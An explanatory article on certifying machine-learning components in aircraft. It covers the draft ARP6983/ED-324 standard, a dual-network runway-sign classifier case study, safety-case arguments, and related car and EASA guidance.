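ARP4754 is easier to apply to neural networks because its objectives treat each component as a black box. For level D software, Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as the low-level requirements from which programmers write the code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, and they conclude that developers can meet all the remaining objectives by ordinary methods. Such light requirements are reasonable for software whose failure would only slightly increase the crew's workload.

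### What the draft would add

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) presents the committee's analysis of the gaps. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The draft defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more trained models together with the data processing they need, which engineers assess as a single unit. The existing standards still apply to the rest of the system.

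Development would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers assess the hazards as usual. They then specify what the constituent must do, how well, and in what operational design domain.
2. They turn the domain into requirements for the data, such as which airports and weather conditions the pictures must show. They collect and label the data and check it against those requirements.
3. They train the network and freeze its weights.
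4. They test the frozen network on data kept back from training, to check that it performs well enough across the domain and that small changes to the input do not upset it.
5. Software or hardware engineers build the version that will fly, following the existing standards, and check that it gives the same outputs as the network that passed the tests.

The biggest change is reviewing data as if it were a set of requirements. If the requirements include snow but the dataset has none, an inspector can find the omission without understanding the network's weights. The last step also matters because a different computer may round numbers differently.

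The standard's first issue would cover only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers during training. Networks would not be allowed to keep learning in service, because test results apply only to the weights that engineers tested. Waymo's software updates weakened the evidence from earlier miles for the same reason, and a network that learned continuously would have that problem on every flight. The first issue would also leave out information security and human factors, and engineers could not use it for anything above level C.

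The publication date has slipped. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for 31 December 2025. The presentation to the FAA that August gave a date of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments on the first ballot. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December 2026, with reports on worked examples and reinforcement learning to follow by mid-2027.

The standard would become a route to approval only if regulators endorsed it as an acceptable means of complying with their rules. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, explained that the committee wants this endorsement. Until then, regulators can write special conditions for individual kinds of product. The UK CAA wrote *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, for example, because the ordinary specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately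 cover learned systems.

### A network that reads runway signs

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a certification exercise for a network that reads the signs beside airport taxiways, which tell pilots where they are and where they must stop. The researchers used their own extension of DO-178C, which has much the same steps as the draft.

The first step was to assess the consequences of a failure, which depend on how the aircraft uses the network. If the network only displays signs to a pilot who is already watching the taxiway, level D is enough. If it warns the crew or applies the brakes when the aircraft is about to pass a stopping point without permission, level C is required. A version that helped an aircraft taxi by itself would need level B or A.

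The team chose the warning system. To reach level C, they used two networks, each developed to level D, and a program that compares their answers. If the networks report different signs, or place the sign in clearly different parts of the picture, the program marks the result as invalid. The networks have different designs, and different people built them in different programming languages. One was trained on pictures from the flight simulator FlightGear, the other on pictures from X-Plane.

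The data requirements listed three American airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day. They also set three ranges each for the camera's height, sideways position and distance from the sign. The team tagged every picture with the conditions it showed, so a program could count how many pictures supported each requirement.

In one dataset of 552 pictures, 48 showed snow. Even if the team had used all 48 for testing and the network had read every one correctly, its error rate in snow could still be about 6 percent. The conditions can combine in 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 ways, so more than half of the combinations must have no picture. The records link each requirement to some pictures, but they do not show that the network can read a distant sign in fog at dusk.

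The newly trained network achieved an average precision of 100 percent on its test pictures. The team counted the two networks as agreeing if the area where their boxes overlap, divided by the total area the boxes cover, was at least 0.32. At this threshold, two boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still count as agreeing. The team chose the threshold so that the system would be available more than 95 percent of the time, not by calculating how many dangerous errors it would let through.

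The team examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They met 14 directly. For four objectives on testing the executable code, they tested the networks instead. They could not meet the other five for either network, including tracing the design to requirements and measuring how much of the design the tests covered. For these, they argued that the architecture compensated by including a second network and a comparison program.

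The pictures show signs 10 to 16 metres away. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so it would pass the sign even if both networks read it immediately. A useful system would need to read signs from further away, and the team would have to collect new data for that.

### Why nobody has gone beyond level C

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a second example at level C, a network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing approach. The target is at most one failure in 10,000 approaches. Its developers trained it on every runway where it would be used. Restricting the domain to these runways removes one source of distribution shift, but the weather and light can still differ from those in the training images.

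By the rule of three, a developer could support that target with 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. That is expensive but possible, especially with recorded or simulated flights. The typical limits for levels B and A, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, would take 30 million and 3 billion failure-free hours. Developers of conventional software rely on traceability and coverage instead of that much testing, but a network cannot meet those demands.

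Christensen and colleagues likewise report that researchers have shown compatibility with the existing process only up to level C, for selected applications, and that standard verification methods are insufficient above that level. Their own safety net for collision avoidance is a partial exception because its complete table of correct answers serves as the specification, but nobody has such a table for runway signs.

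ARP4754 allows designers to split a function between independent parts and develop some of them to a lower level, which is how two level D networks could serve a level C function. For now, though, networks alone could not serve a function whose failure would be catastrophic, because either two parts must reach level B, or one must reach level A and the others at least level C. A level C network could contribute to such a function only alongside an independent level A part, which would have to be conventional.

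All of this depends on the networks' errors being independent, and different designs may not be enough to ensure that. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The errors of the larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies and architectures. Two small image networks with separate training data may have less correlated errors, but the sign readers share one camera, so a dirty lens would affect both. If both miss a sign, their outputs agree and the comparison program does not reject them.

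### Building a safety case for the sign reader

A safety case explains how all this evidence supports the conclusion that the aircraft is safe, which may be unclear from the evidence alone. It starts from a claim, such as "the sign reader is acceptably safe for warning crews at these three airports". The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones that somebody can check.

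For the sign reader, the argument could be that its developers know how a wrong reading could cause harm, that each network is accurate in the conditions it will meet, and that the comparison program catches most of the remaining errors. It needs at least these supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developers have identified the ways a wrong reading could cause harm | Hazard assessment | Crews may come to rely on the warnings and look for signs less carefully |
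| The data represent the airports and conditions of use | Tags, counts and checks of the labels | The pictures are simulated, and many combinations are missing |
| Each network reads signs accurately enough | Results on pictures kept back from training | The results hold only for similar pictures |
| The two networks seldom make the same mistake | Different designs, data and developers | The published study does not report how often both were wrong together |
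| The aircraft's computer runs the networks correctly | Comparison of outputs on the same pictures | Small differences in rounding |

The last claim is the easiest to support, because engineers can run both versions on as many pictures as they like. The claims about representative data and shared mistakes are the weakest parts of the argument. As with the taxiing network and its monitor, separate tests of the two networks cannot show how often they fail together. Using different programmers and programming languages makes shared mistakes less likely, but the developers would need a large set of real pictures to find out by how much.

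Small doubts also add up. A reviewer who is 90 percent sure of each of the five claims, and whose doubts are unrelated, should be only 59 percent sure that all five are true.

People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe, which can make them careless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long service record must be safe, and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. A false assumption about training data would be harder to notice than one about the Nimrod's pipes and ducts, which inspectors could examine.

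Researchers have recently tried to make weak arguments easier to spot. Tan's survey includes AMLAS, a 2021 method for building a safety case in stages alongside a learned component. It also includes reusable safety-case templates that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2026, with catalogues of claims and arguments and seven families of evidence. The templates can remind a developer of a claim that others have needed, but a developer can also fill one in without thinking.

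Tan's remedy is to decide before a test what evidence would be enough and what will happen if it falls short. Tan tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, in which an AI system wrote the program that defined the part's shape. The program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses looked acceptable too, but an agreed check on the accuracy of the calculation was inconclusive, so the stresses did not pass and Tan referred them to an engineer's judgement. Without a rule agreed beforehand, the stresses might easily have been accepted.

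### Cars, and Europe's regulator

Safety cases have a larger role in the standards for driverless cars. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in March 2023, requires one for the complete vehicle. Philip Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was its main original author. The standard has long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the safety case should address, but it does not prescribe how to design the vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It adds steps for data, training and an assurance argument to the car industry's existing safety standards. As a "publicly available specification", it needed less agreement than a full international standard.

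Neither document sets an upper limit like aviation's level C. A car that uses a camera to detect pedestrians needs a network to do it, and a failure can kill, so a similar limit would rule out most driverless cars. Aviation can wait because its aircraft already fly safely without learned components in critical roles.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own guidance, which it summarised for other regulators in September (EASA, 2026). The agency published the second issue of its concept paper on AI in March 2024 and a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026. The guidance adds a cycle of data preparation, training and model verification to the usual V-shaped development diagram, making it a W. It also sorts applications by how much they leave to people, from Level 1, where AI assists a person, to Level 3, where it may act with little or no human involvement. These levels are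 separate from design assurance levels, so a Level 1 application can still be dangerous if it misleads a pilot.

The proposed third issue goes further than ARP6983 by extending to reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. EASA took comments on it until 12 August. EASA is more cautious about binding rules. Its first proposal, published on 10 November 2025, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA intends to limit how critical such systems may be at first and to prevent safety-related ones from learning continuously. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

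### Can a good process justify trust in a network?

Supporters of the draft's approach can point out that aviation already trusts flight-control software because of how it was developed, without testing it for a billion hours. Airliners have carried programs developed under DO-178 and its successors since the 1980s, and crashes caused by coding errors have been extremely rare. If careful development made those programs reliable, careful data selection and thorough testing might do the same for neural networks.

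A process can prevent some failures. For example, a data requirement listing the times of day that the pictures must cover would have ruled out the version of the taxiing network that Cofer's team trained only on morning pictures.

Critics reply that such records document diligence without limiting what the network can do. The coverage objective supports their view, since a developer can satisfy it with one picture. So do the ACAS Xu networks, because 1.5 million simulated flights did not reveal the fatal encounters that Bak and Tran later found through a systematic search. In a NASA presentation, Neogi (2023) urged engineers to establish the limits of what current processes and metrics can show for new technologies. The presentation recommends starting with uses that are not safety-critical, then moving to functions with clear requirements, a way to check the answer and a way to intervene.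 Tan reports that Bloomfield and Rushby argued similarly in 2025 that if engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, they should compensate with the architecture, for example with a strongly assured guard.

The record of conventional software gives limited reassurance about networks, because it mainly shows that DO-178's process is good at turning requirements into correct code. The process is weaker at ensuring that the requirements themselves are right. The software that repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, causing crashes that killed 346 people, did what its requirements specified, but those requirements let it act on the reading of a single faulty sensor. For a network, training data largely take the place of requirements, so this weakness matters more.

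Architecture and proof also need process evidence. The sign reader's architecture depends on its two networks being independent, and the evidence for that is a record of who built them and with what data. A proof covers a requirement only as formalised. Tan stresses that a checker can be sound while the formal version leaves out part of what people wanted, so engineers have to check by hand that the formal version is complete. The committee has considered proof, since EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) series includes an episode on formal methods in the draft, with Darren Cofer as one of its experts.

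The two sides disagree less in practice than in principle, because the committee chose the level C limit to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. At that level, developers can often test the failure rate directly, so they don't have to rely on process evidence alone. Process evidence is then useful support for the measured rate, provided the test conditions match those in service. For levels B and A, no practical amount of testing could confirm the rate, and the critics have the better argument.

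A stored map of the airport's signs, checked against the aircraft's GPS position, would probably make the sign reader safer than another network would, because the map does not rely on interpreting the picture. However, the map could be out of date.
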